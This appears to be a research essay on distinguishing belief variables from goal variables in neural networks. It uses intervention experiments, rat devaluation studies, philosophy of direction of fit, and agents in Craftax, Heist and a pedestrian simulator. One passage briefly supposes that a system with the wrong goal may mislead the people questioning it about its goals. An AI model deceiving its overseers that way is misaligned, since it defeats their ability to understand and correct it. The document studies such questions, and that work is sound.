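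von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove a general result of this kind. They ask when a researcher can recover hidden variables and the causal links between them from data on the effects of interventions, without knowing which variable each intervention targeted. When two variables both affect a third and neither affects the other, as with belief, want and action, no such data can determine which of the two is which. Nor can the data fix the scale on which each variable takes its values. For any intervention in one version of the model, there is an intervention on equally many variables in the relabelled version that produces the same observations.

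They also show that, under certain conditions, two different interventions on each variable are enough to recover everything, including how strongly each variable influences the others, except the variables' order and scale. An experimenter with the cheese and the bell knows more than this because they chose the layout in every run. They can argue for the labels based on what sets each variable and what uses it, but that argument needs evidence from outside the table. Numerical credences and utilities leave even more room for rescaling.

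Economists face much the same problem with people. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half. They may do this because they care about fairness, as experimenters have inferred, or because they are selfish and expect the other player to reject low offers. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations, and four of the six offer exactly half. He recommends asking people what they expect, as a probability, and using the answers alongside their choices.

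A second output can do the same for the mouse. Suppose the mouse also answers the question "Where is the cheese?", and that its answer depends on the layout variable alone. From the same base run, the hypotheses now predict both a turn and an answer:

| What the place holds | Source (1,0) | Source (0,1) | Source (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief variable | turns right, answers "right" | turns left, answers "left" | turns right, answers "right" |
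| Goal variable | turns left, answers "left" | turns right, answers "left" | turns right, answers "left" |
| Target-location variable | turns right, answers "left" | turns right, answers "left" | turns left, answers "left" |
| Layout and want together | turns right, answers "right" | turns right, answers "left" | turns left, answers "right" |

One factor now affects both the turn and the answer, and the other affects only the turn. With the answer, we can also tell a target location from a place that holds the layout and the want side by side, which we could not do from the turns alone. Extra outputs seem to help more generally. When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations that passed their tests fell significantly as they added functions, up to four.

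We can call the factor behind the answer a belief, though, only if we assume that the answer is sincere. The flipped description still fits a mouse that lies. A mouse that believes the cheese is on the right, wants the bell, and always says the opposite of what it believes will turn left and answer "left", just like an honest mouse that wants the cheese and believes it is on the left. Manski likewise largely assumes that people's reported expectations match what they believe. This is fairly safe for most survey questions, but less so for a system suspected of having the wrong goal, which may have a reason to mislead.

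Even a sincere answer may not come from the variable that steers the mouse. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) finds that multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can report spatial facts without having them in a form they can use. In one test on a model with 9 billion parameters, 384 swaps of intermediate states on 16 pairs of inputs had some effect but never produced the expected output. If the mouse keeps one record of the cheese for answering and another for steering, swapping the steering record will make it turn right, left and right across the three sources while it answers "left" every time. The steering record may still be a belief, but the mouse's answers would no longer be evidence that it is.

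## Choosing runs in which only the want or only the belief differs

The cheese-and-bell table assumes that an experimenter can change what the mouse wants without also changing where it believes the cheese is. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem with rats since around 1980. They can't tell a rat to want something else, so they had to find indirect ways to change what it wants and ways to check that the change had worked.

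### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a sucrose pellet. It may press because it wants the pellet and believes that pressing will produce one. Or it may press from habit, because pressing has produced pellets in this box before and the sight of the lever is now enough to trigger the press. As long as the pellets keep coming, the two kinds of rat behave the same way.

Outcome devaluation is the standard way to tell goal-directed pressing from habit. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unattractive, and then returns the rat to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing delivers no food. A rat that was pressing to get the food should press less, because it no longer wants the food. A rat with a habit should press about as much as before, because nothing has happened to change the habit.

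*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment to show this with illness, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat the pellets and injected those rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. A second group also ate pellets and fell ill, but at separate times. The first group began to eat fewer pellets, and in the extinction test it pressed less than the second. Adams and Dickinson also gave rats a different food that arrived whether or not they pressed. Rats pressed less if they had been made ill after eating the food they worked for than if they had been made ill after eating the free food, so the illness had not simply made them avoid the lever.

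Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a drink. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. After fifteen sessions with water, the rats had one 30-minute session with sugar solution. Eight received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. During the sugar session, the two groups had worked at nearly the same rate, doing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times.

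The next day, during a half-hour session without rewards, the rats that had fallen ill straight away did the second action much less than the other rats. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 experiments. But they did the first action just as often as the others, so they passed the test only on the second action.

A second experiment helps to explain this. All the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar solution again before the extinction test. These rats did the first action less than rats that had tasted only water, but the extra taste made no difference to the second action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action nearest the reward responds to the illness directly, whereas the earlier action depends on how much the rat has learned to value the sugar by tasting it. Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational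 control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making hungry rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing in an extinction test, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while less hungry.

So an animal can be averse to something and still work for it. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, suggests that the rat returns to the lever because it still wants the sugar and doesn't yet know that it is averse to it. Butterfill counts this persistence as evidence that the rat acts for a purpose, since an association with something the rat now dislikes ought to hold it back. But a pure habit would persist too, so the second experiment is better evidence against a habit. Those rats had learned nothing new about the lever or the chain, so they most likely performed the first action less because of what they now thought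 of the sugar.

The treatment did not change what the rats wanted until they had the extra taste. An experimenter who skipped that taste and looked only at the first action might have wrongly concluded that the rats were not acting on a want at all.

### Why the test comes without food

If the lever still delivered the spoiled sugar, even a rat pressing purely out of habit would taste something disgusting and gradually stop. Balleine and colleagues ran a session like this after the extinction test in their first experiment. Both groups began at similar rates, but the rats with the spoiled sugar quickly cut back on both actions, including the one that the illness alone had not affected.

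Delivering food during a test can also hide a real deficit. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that damage to a part of the brain that handles taste weakened the effect of devaluation on rats' behavior, but only in an extinction test, where no food is delivered. Rats in that test have to remember how much the food is worth to them, and the damaged rats apparently could not do this well. When food was delivered, they could judge its worth from the food itself.

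### Changing what the action does

Wanting the food explains the pressing only if the rat also believes that pressing produces it. To test for this belief, the experimenter keeps the food attractive but changes what pressing does. The experimenter can give the rat just as much food when it does not press or, more harshly, use an omission schedule, in which food arrives only if the rat does not press. A rat that presses because it believes pressing produces food should stop once it learns that pressing no longer does.

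Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, defend a rule that they had proposed in 1990. They hold that nobody should explain an animal's action by belief and desire unless experiments show that the action comes from a rational combination of the two. There are two criteria:

- **The desire criterion.** The action changes appropriately when the experimenter changes how much the animal wants the outcome.
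- **The belief criterion.** The action changes appropriately when the experimenter changes the link between the action and the outcome.

An action has to meet both criteria. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. If the animal's behavior doesn't change, the animal may have no relevant belief or desire, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting them to want sugar solution more. The rats press the lever as before, and the researcher wrongly concludes that pressing has nothing to do with desire. Dickinson and Dawson had found that pressing does change with thirst, but only in rats that have already consumed both the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty.

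Heyes and Dickinson defend their criteria as useful in practice, not as logically decisive. They think the greater danger is that explanations by belief and desire will be made to fit any result. People are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning to the light this way, so someone has to specify when such an explanation is unacceptable.

Allen and Bekoff also questioned the omission test. In Hershberger's experiment, chicks kept approaching a food bowl even though approaching was the wrong way to get the food. They still got food about 30% of the time, and Allen and Bekoff suggested that this might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching works.

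Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. A small visual signal had always come before food, and the pigeon had learned to peck at the signal. Then the experimenters arranged that pecking at it canceled the food. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, so the signal was followed by food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed two of these cycles, and Heyes and Dickinson add that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

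The cycles are hard to reconcile with Allen and Bekoff's suggestion. If occasional food after a peck sustained the belief, food that came when the pigeon didn't peck should have weakened it. Instead, that food brought the pecking back. The argument is good, but the figures come from a single bird, and it rules out only one belief. The pigeon's pecking rose and fell with how well the signal predicted food, so something in the bird tracked this, but there was no sign of a belief about what pecking does.

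Finally, Allen and Bekoff argued that a belief or desire might cause behavior that isn't a rational way to get anything, and that this behavior could still be evidence of the belief or desire. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell it from behavior with no belief or desire behind it. Evolution has fitted animals to their natural surroundings, so even a mindless reaction looks sensible there. The difference can be seen only in an unusual arrangement where the normal links no longer hold. The same is true of a network, as we saw with the maze-solving mouse once the cheese could be anywhere.

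### The same design in a network

Suppose a language model moves through a text maze, like the agent that Arghal and colleagues studied, except that its instructions say which of two objects to reach. In the base run, the instructions name the cheese, which is on the left. One set of source runs keeps the map but changes the instructions to name the bell. A second set keeps the instructions but swaps the cheese and the bell on the map. If the agent instead read from its input which object currently earns reward, the first set would change that part of the input.

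The two sets correspond to sources (0,1) and (1,0) in the cheese-and-bell table, and the table's predictions apply to them too. Exchanging the objects also has the same effect as changing the lever, since turning left used to lead to the cheese and now leads to the bell.

An instruction to fetch the bell gives the agent a goal, but the agent may also learn from it that there is a bell. If the base instructions never mention a bell, the swap could transfer this belief along with the goal. It is safer to mention both objects in every version of the instructions and change only which one the agent should reach.

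The rat experiments also suggest controls. The delayed injection gave rats the same drug without spoiling the sugar, and the free food let the experimenters spoil something that had nothing to do with the lever. Both have counterparts among the source runs:

| In the rat experiments | In the source run | If the place holds only the goal, the agent in the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Illness straight after the sugar | Same map, instructions name the bell | heads for the bell |
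| Illness six hours later | Same map, same aim in other words | still heads for the cheese |
| Illness after the free food | Same map and aim, but the instructions change the value of an object that is not in the maze | still heads for the cheese |
| The action no longer brings the food | Same instructions, objects exchanged | still heads for the cheese where it really is |

The second row guards against the common mistake of treating sensitivity to wording as evidence of a goal variable. Any change of instructions changes some words, and a swap might disturb the agent merely by bringing in activations from an unfamiliar sentence. If swapping in activations from a reworded instruction with the same aim changes the agent's route nearly as often as swapping in those from a new aim, the swapped location is sensitive to wording. The third row is less clear-cut, because a goal variable might well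 record the value of the missing object, but that value should not affect the choice between cheese and bell.

An experiment on a network also needs a counterpart to the test without food. Only the swapped place should inform the agent of the new aim. The experimenter must not train the network further after the swap, and must leave out scores and messages such as "wrong object", because the agent could adjust to those regardless of what the swap did.

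The old aim also causes a problem, because the base run's instructions are still in the text after the swap. A language model can read them again in later layers, and it processes the text again when it chooses its second move. It may head for the bell for one step and then go back to pursuing the cheese. An experimenter who scored only the final destination would then see no effect. It is better to score the first move after the swap, or to repeat the swap at every step, and to report which method was used. Deleting the old instructions is a poor solution because it changes the base run in a second way.

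### A want that never varies

All of this requires an agent whose aim changes from run to run, and many simple agents always have the same aim. If the maze network of Mini and colleagues has a goal variable that always means "cheese", swapping its value between runs replaces "cheese" with "cheese" and changes nothing.

The swap would change nothing if the place had no effect on the mouse, or if the network had no goal variable and its weights simply turned the sight of cheese into steps toward it. The experimenter therefore can't tell from the failed swap which of these is true, however many mazes they try.

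An aim that changes only when the facts do causes a similar problem. Bush ran into this in *Searching for Goals*, a study of an agent that plays Craftax. The game is a two-dimensional one inspired by Minecraft, in which the player must survive, gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and is rewarded for a series of achievements. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. Bush trained it for a billion steps of play.

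Bush first trained linear probes to predict which of several plausible goals the agent was pursuing from its activations. The probes were accurate, but probes given the raw observation were just as accurate. Bush then used the first probes' directions to push the agent's activations toward other goals, and the agent did not pursue them. Bush concludes from the probes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

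The probes support that conclusion less than they seem to. As Bush notes, the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what it should do next. A probe on the raw observation can then predict the goal, so a probe on the activations can do little better, even if the agent does store its current goal somewhere. The useful comparison is between moments with the same surroundings and inventory but different goals, and this agent may never have produced any. The failed steering is more direct evidence, although it covers only the directions these probes found.

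The agent's reward had never varied, so Bush next created agents with different rewards. Bush trained copies of the original agent for another 50 million steps each, using a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. Bush then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and transplanted only the most changed ones into the original agent.

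Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the retrained copy's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for it to do as well as the copy on the new reward, averaged over 1,000 episodes. With 50,000 transplanted weights, the agent crafted torches, built bridges across water or killed cows, depending on which copy the weights came from.

A transplant changes the weights rather than the activations, so it is not an interchange intervention. It still avoids the obstacle, because the inserted weights come from an agent with a different reward history.

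Bush doubts that the transplanted weights are goals, and calls the results inconclusive. The weights might compute how attractive each action is given a goal. But the agent doesn't seem to plan far ahead, so the new weights may just strengthen immediate reactions, such as a tendency to collect coal when it is nearby. Each set of weights is also specific to one goal. Bush found no single location that could be set to any goal, and so could not give the agent a goal that its training had not already supplied. Bush describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that one can at least partly redirect.

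The rat experiments give another reason for doubt. In Balleine and colleagues' second experiment, the rats tasted the spoiled sugar before the test without having to work for it, so the taste could affect the first action only through what they thought of the sugar. Bush's copies, by contrast, spent 50 million steps playing the game itself under the new reward. They had plenty of time to pick up new habits, such as hitting any cow in sight, and a transplant would carry over a habit as easily as a want. It could also carry over something like a belief, because an agent that had wanted reward all along, and had learned that cows now bring it, would also go after cows.

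A closer counterpart to devaluation would be to retrain the copy in a small pen where a cow always stands next to it, transplant the changed weights into the original agent, and release that agent into the full game. If it crosses the map to reach distant cows, using skills it learned before the transplant, the transplant has probably changed something like a want. An agent that had only acquired a stronger habit of hitting nearby cows would have no reason to go looking for them.

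### A network with labeled wants and beliefs

Nobody knows beforehand which part of the maze network or the Craftax agent holds a want, or whether any part does. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network and chose which part would hold a want. The network uses the trajectories of simulated pedestrians to predict where they are going.

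The simulated town has 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat and places to study. Each walker has fixed preferences and a list of places it believes are open. All 24 are open, but in most setups the walker wrongly believes that three to five are closed. The simulator picks a category according to the walker's preferences, then a place in that category that the walker believes is open, and sends the walker there by a nearly shortest route.

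The network estimates the walker's desires from ten of its earlier walks, and its beliefs from those walks together with five recent ones. A walker that used to visit a café and has stopped going may believe it is closed. The estimates are two lists of 24 numbers, which Doering and colleagues call the desire channel and the belief channel. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these two channels and a summary of the current walk so far. During training, the researchers gave the network the true desires and beliefs from the simulator, so each channel learned to represent what it is named after.

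They could then edit one channel without changing the other. For the desire edit, they replaced the walker's estimated desires with those typical of another category, such as food instead of study. One version used the average of the network's own estimates for walks with that aim, which makes it close to a borrowed value. The other used a list the researchers wrote by hand. For the belief edit, they marked the walker's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The results below are in percentage points of predicted probability, measured when the network had processed half of each walk. "New walkers" are ones whose preferences did not appear in training.

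| Edit | What changes | Familiar walkers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, averaged estimates | New category gains | about 15 | 13.5 |
| Desire, list written by hand | New category gains | 34.4 | about 33 |
| Belief | Actual destination loses | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Belief | Other places in its category gain | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both edits push the prediction in the right direction, but the belief edit does so weakly. The sizes of the two effects are not strictly comparable. The desire edit rewrites a whole list, while the belief edit mostly changes one entry because most of the other places in the category were already marked as open. Still, the belief edit's effect is much too small. In the simulator, a walker never heads for a place it believes is closed, so a perfect model would have cut the probability of that destination to zero.

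The evidence for the belief edit is also less secure. The tests treat each walk as independent, but the walks in each group came from only fifteen walkers. When Doering and colleagues first averaged each walker's results, the drop became borderline for familiar walkers (p = 0.052) but remained clear for new walkers (p = 0.0006).

The researchers also trained a version of the network without the belief channel. It predicted destinations about as well as the full network (within one percentage point), whereas a version without the desire channel did much worse. Someone who judged the channels by how much they improve prediction would have discarded the belief channel, even though beliefs do guide these walkers. Beliefs seldom change where a walker goes, because it believes that at most five of the 24 places are closed, and it may not have wanted to visit those.

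The remedy is to choose runs in which the belief matters more. Doering and colleagues trained another version on walkers that believed up to twelve places were closed. Setting every entry in the belief channel to open then shifted the predicted destinations more than twice as far as in the original version, by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. A swap test on an agent needs such runs too, because if the agent would have turned left whatever it believed, a source run that changes only its belief can't reveal where the belief is.

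The two channels are cleanly separated because the researchers supplied the labels and built the network around them. The researchers do not claim that a network could have found the channels without labels. Both channels also describe the walker rather than the network. In this report's terms, the desire channel is a belief variable of the network, because it holds what the network believes a walker wants. The network's own aim, if it has one, is to predict destinations correctly, and that is the same in every run.

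## Checking what sets the variable and what uses it

Doering and colleagues labeled their two channels, but an ordinary network has no labels, and swaps alone cannot provide them. Philosophers have mostly tried to distinguish beliefs from desires by how each relates to the facts.

### The shopping list and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may match word for word. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing the list. If the detective recorded that purchase as butter, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it.

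Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Beliefs, like the record, are meant to match the world, while desires, like the list, are meant to have the world match them. A variable's content isn't enough to classify it, since "butter" can appear on both the list and the record. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that later writers misread Anscombe, and that she was comparing mistaken judgments with mistaken actions, not two kinds of mental state.

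In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith replaced talk of what a state is "meant" to do, which is hard to measure, with a claim about causes. Suppose someone in a state with the content *p* has a perception with the content that *p* is false. The state tends to disappear if it is a belief, but if it is a desire, it tends to persist and move the person to make *p* true. For example, someone who believes there is butter in the fridge will usually stop believing it after seeing the empty shelf, while someone who wants butter in the fridge will still want it and go to the shop.

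This version seems to describe an experiment in which a researcher shows the agent that *p* is false, then checks whether the variable changes and what the agent does next.

### What counts as contrary evidence

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, ask what Smith means by "perception". A fact cannot remove a belief until the person takes it in, so Smith's definition needs a mental state that carries the information. If that state is the belief that *p* is false, Smith has defined belief in terms of belief. Smith avoids this by requiring only that *p* appear false, whether or not the person trusts the appearance. But an appearance that the person distrusts has no tendency to remove the belief. For example, experienced drivers often see what look like puddles on a hot, dry road but still believe the road is dry.

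We could require the person to treat the appearance as evidence. But treating something as evidence that the road is wet means believing that it supports that conclusion, so the account is circular again. Sobel and Copp also try allowing any incoming state with the content that *p* is false. Then desires can disappear too, because someone who has become content with never having seen Paris may stop wanting to see it.

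They give counterexamples in both directions. Fred is sure that it won't rain, even under enormous black clouds that he admits look like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. Smith's test implies that neither has a belief. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers football team, but only while they are winning. Her desire for them to do well disappears when she sees them losing, as a belief would.

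Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds a more serious case. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although it was no better, and suggested that the women had adapted to having less access to health care. Law thinks the women lost their desire for good care because they knew they would not get it.

Smith could reply that "tends to" allows for exceptions, just as sugar is soluble even if it fails to dissolve in water that already holds all the sugar it can. Law rejects this reply with the example of a teacher who draws two equal lines with a meter stick and then adds the end marks that make them look unequal (the Müller-Lyer illusion). The teacher still believes that the lines are equal, and we have no reason to think that this belief tends to disappear and that something is preventing it.

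These are good objections to a definition of belief, but an experimenter needs only a sign of belief. Doctors use fever as a sign of infection without defining infection as fever. The circularity is harder to escape because it also arises in experiments. Suppose the experimenter shows a network that the cheese has moved, and the variable stays the same. It may be a goal variable, or it may be a belief variable in a network that didn't register the new picture or discounted it. To rule out the second possibility, the experimenter has to find some other state that changed as a belief should, and so has to identify one belief in order to test for another.

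How much this matters depends on the system. The maze network of Mini and colleagues uses only the current image, so it has little basis for treating that image as wrong, whereas a language model can process a sentence and treat it as false.

### Intentions, reasons and causes

Lloyd Humberstone proposed an alternative in 1992 that adds a second level of attitudes. Frost sets it out in two formulas, where B*p* means believing that *p*, W*p* means wanting *p*, and the stroke means "given that":

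- For a belief: Intend (not B*p* / not *p*).
- For a want: Intend (*p* / W*p*).

On this account, a state is a belief because the person intends not to have it if it is false, and a want because the person intends the world to be as they want it. Frost objects that people do not intend to satisfy every desire. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette but intend not to have one. Humberstone admits that "intend" is too strong, but offers no better word. The account is also circular, because intentions are among the desire-like states it is supposed to explain. An experimenter who adopted it would have to find an intention before identifying a goal variable.

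Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, appeals to reasons instead. On this account, we have reason to change our beliefs in light of the world, whereas our desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, still works with this account and quotes its definition of desire, on which a desire that *P* gives you a subjective reason to bring *P* about if *P* is not the case. The hot road is less of a problem here, because a driver who knows about such illusions has no reason to stop believing that the road is dry. But measuring a network's activations doesn't show what the network has reason to do. At best, the experimenter can observe how its states and actions change, and use those changes to argue about its reasons.

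Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, doubts that we can tell goals from beliefs using only counterfactuals, which describe what a state would do if things were different. Suppose one farmer wants it to rain tomorrow and another predicts that it will, and the day stays dry. In both cases, the weather doesn't match what the farmer's state represents. We call the prediction false and the want unfulfilled, but to do so we must already know which state is which. Kissine concludes that no counterfactual definition can separate the two until we have decided what would satisfy each.

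Kissine therefore turns to what causes a state and what the state causes. A perceptual belief has to come from the person's contact with the thing it is about. An intention has to bring about the thing it is about, in a way the person controls. If someone hoists your arm with a rope, you have not carried out your intention to raise it. A desire requires neither link, so a thirsty person's desire for water is satisfied however the water arrives. An experimenter can therefore look for the right kind of cause for a belief and the right kind of effect for an intention, but a desire alone is harder to identify.

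### Information and use

Chalmers draws a similar distinction between two ways of deciding what an internal state represents. The first, information, is based on what causes the state. If a unit in a network reliably responds to cats, this suggests that it represents cats. The second, use, is based on what the state causes. If amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats or seek them out, this also suggests that it represents cats. Few philosophers think either is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open.

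An interchange intervention tests how the model uses a variable. The experimenter chooses the source run by its input, so they know something about what produced the inserted value, but the score depends only on that value's downstream effects.

A probe tests whether a network's activations carry information about something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that if representing something means carrying information about it, then a successful probe is evidence of a representation. Chalmers finds the case stronger when researchers add an intervention. The paper's example is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe could tell whether a particular square held a black tile. When researchers changed the activations from the pattern for black to the pattern for white, the network chose moves that suited a white tile.

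Researchers have mostly used both methods to look for states that resemble beliefs. Chalmers discusses causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt part of a language model's input, then restore activations from the uncorrupted run one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Meng and colleagues used it to find middle layers that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers can then edit such a layer so that the model's output places the tower in Rome and even includes advice to fly there to see it.

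This method relies almost entirely on how the variable is used. It looks for whatever makes the model state a fact, and Chalmers observes that in its current form it does not apply to desires or goals. He suggests that researchers might extend it to sentences such as "My goal is that ...", but they would then need some assurance that the model describes its goals accurately.

Probes have a different problem because training one requires the right answer for every example. In Othello the answer is on the board, but researchers can't directly observe what a system wants. They usually substitute what the agent does next. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of the Craftax study, the probes' targets included the next item the agent would gather and the next achievement it would complete. These may not be the agent's goals, since an agent that gathers wood next may want it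 for a pickaxe. Instructions can supply better labels, provided that the agent adopts the goal they give it.

### Three checks to run beside the swap

Belief variables and goal variables should differ in both what sets them and what uses them. The facts set a belief variable, and the agent uses it to pursue whatever goal it has. Instructions, needs or training set a goal variable, which steers the agent toward the same result in many circumstances.

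Suppose an agent has instructions either to fetch some cheese or to keep away from it, and can also answer questions about where it is. The experimenter can then run three checks:

| Check | Belief variable | Goal variable | Target-location variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent that the cheese has moved | changes | stays the same | usually changes |
| Test the variable in several tasks: fetching the cheese, avoiding it, saying where it is | affects all three | decides between fetching and avoiding, but not the answer | affects the route, but not the answer |
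| Keep the instructions and vary the walls, the starting point and the position of the cheese | changes only when the cheese moves | stays the same and keeps producing the same kind of result | changes whenever the best place to head for changes |

The first check alone would not have settled the argument about the cheese-tracking channels. It can also mislead about wants, since some wants depend on evidence. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory argues that desiring to do something just is believing that you have a reason to do it. His examples are persuasive even if you reject his theory. You might stop wanting to vote Conservative if someone showed you there was no good reason to. If a friend offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather.

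Many of an agent's wants depend on its beliefs. If it wants a key because it believes a door is locked, it should stop wanting the key when it sees the door open. A variable that responds to evidence may therefore still be a goal variable. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can vary the key's position and the state of the door separately. Moving the key should change a belief about its position but have little effect on the want, because the agent still has a reason to want the key. Opening the door removes that reason without moving the key, so it should change the want and leave the belief as it was.

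The opposite error is to mistake a belief-like state for a want because it doesn't change in response to evidence. Archer points out in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* that assuming and fantasizing resemble belief in presenting something as being so, but nobody has to give up an assumption or a fantasy merely because it is false. An agent that plans by working out what it could do if a door were open has to represent the door as open even while seeing that it is shut. An experimenter who found that this variable didn't respond to the sight of the shut door might conclude that the agent wanted the door open.

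The second check helps avoid inferring too much from a single task. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding requires a representation to carry information that the system uses for some particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that including the task in the definition makes the resulting claims less general, and so less useful as explanations. If a variable only helps an agent fetch cheese, it could be anything that leads the agent to the cheese. If it also helps the agent avoid cheese and say where the cheese is, it more likely records the cheese's position.

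Avoidance also allows a swap like the one from source (1,1), where the two runs differ in both aim and layout. If the base agent avoids cheese on the left and the source agent fetches cheese on the right, both turn right. Copying the source's belief about where the cheese is makes the base agent turn left, while copying the source's target location leaves it turning right.

But a goal can affect many tasks as well. An agent's desire for wood may influence where it walks, what it trades for and what it says about its plans. A stronger clue is that the variable's effect reverses when the agent's aim does, as in the swap from fetching to avoiding. Even this doesn't settle whether the variable is a goal or a belief, because the effect of a desire reverses in the same way when the layout does, as the cheese and the bell showed.

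A belief can also fail the second check because it is narrow. The model with the edited fact about the Eiffel Tower did not reliably use that fact in reverse. Chalmers notes that when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Some would say that such a model has no belief about the tower, and others that it has a patchy one. Either way, failing one task doesn't make the variable a goal.

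The third check is whether the variable persists, as Smith expects a desire to. Persistence alone proves little, because beliefs about things that never change also persist, such as Jim's belief about 2 + 2, and a variable that the network never uses may persist too. The experimenter should therefore also swap the variable's value into several different layouts. If it is a goal variable, the agent should bring about the same kind of result in each layout, by whatever route is available.

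A real want can fail the third check because it has been satisfied. Smith's test covers what happens when the agent perceives that *p* is false, but not what happens when *p* comes true. An agent that has just picked up a key no longer needs to want to pick it up. If the variable changes at that moment, it may be a want that ended once satisfied or a belief that was updated to match the world.

### An agent that collects keys

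This ambiguity arises in a network that plays Heist, which belongs to the same set of games as the cheese maze. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the rules. The player has to steal a gem from behind a series of locks. The locks come in three colors, and each key opens locks of its own color. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the player holds.

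*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is a 2026 summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. The researchers trained a small network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps. The game always required the keys in the order blue, green, red. They then tested the agent in a maze with four arms and no locks, with the gem in one arm and a key in each of the others. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

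Next, the researchers added the same number to every activation in one of the later convolutional layers. With an offset of +4.8, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time and still navigated competently. The researchers found this offset by trying a range of values instead of taking it from another run, so this isn't an interchange intervention. The obvious interpretation is still that the offset changed the agent's goal.

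A good reason to hesitate is that the agent's average activations also jump upward each time it collects an object in normal play. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. The researchers explain the offset as imitating a later stage of the game, when the agent has to pursue a different object.

The offset may therefore have changed the agent's goal from the blue key to the green one. Or the agent's goal may have stayed the same, roughly to collect the next object in the sequence, and the offset may have made it believe the blue key was already collected. Either change would send it to the green key.

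Ordinary play cannot separate these readings because the agent collects things in a fixed order, so what it has collected determines what it will seek next, and vice versa. The researchers' probes identified the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy, but a probe could do just as well by reading a record of what the agent had already collected.

The three checks help only a little. The activations change with the facts, rising when the agent picks up a key. This fits a belief about what the agent has collected, but a desire for the blue key would also end then. The preference for blue persists when the objects change places and when there are no locks to make the order useful, but the activation level does not persist through an episode, so any lasting aim is more likely to be in the weights. I take this as slight evidence for the belief reading, though a variable for the current target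 would also change after every collection. The remaining check needs a second task, but the agent's only task in the four-armed maze was to collect objects.

Another experiment suggests that both readings may be too simple. The researchers found that strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and return to nearly zero once it collects the object there. When they set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked its way to the others. When they shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whichever object was in them. The activations therefore seem to mark places as worth visiting. This mark could depend both on what is in a place and on what the agent is after, much like a target-location variable.

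### A swap with a locked door

The locks provide the missing second task. An agent that believes it has the blue key should expect to get through a blue lock, but an agent that only wants the green key should not.

Suppose an experimenter builds a maze with two routes to the green key, a short one through a blue lock and a long one with no locks. In the source run, the agent has already collected the blue key. In the base run, it stands in the same place but holds nothing, and the blue key is elsewhere in the maze. Copying a whole layer would carry over too much, including the network's representation of the maze, so the experimenter should copy only each channel's average. This is done by shifting the channel's activations in the base run until their average matches that of the source run.

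If the average level records what the agent has already done, the agent should head for the blue lock, which will not open. If the level only determines which object the agent seeks, the agent should want the green key, still register that it has no blue key, and take the long route.

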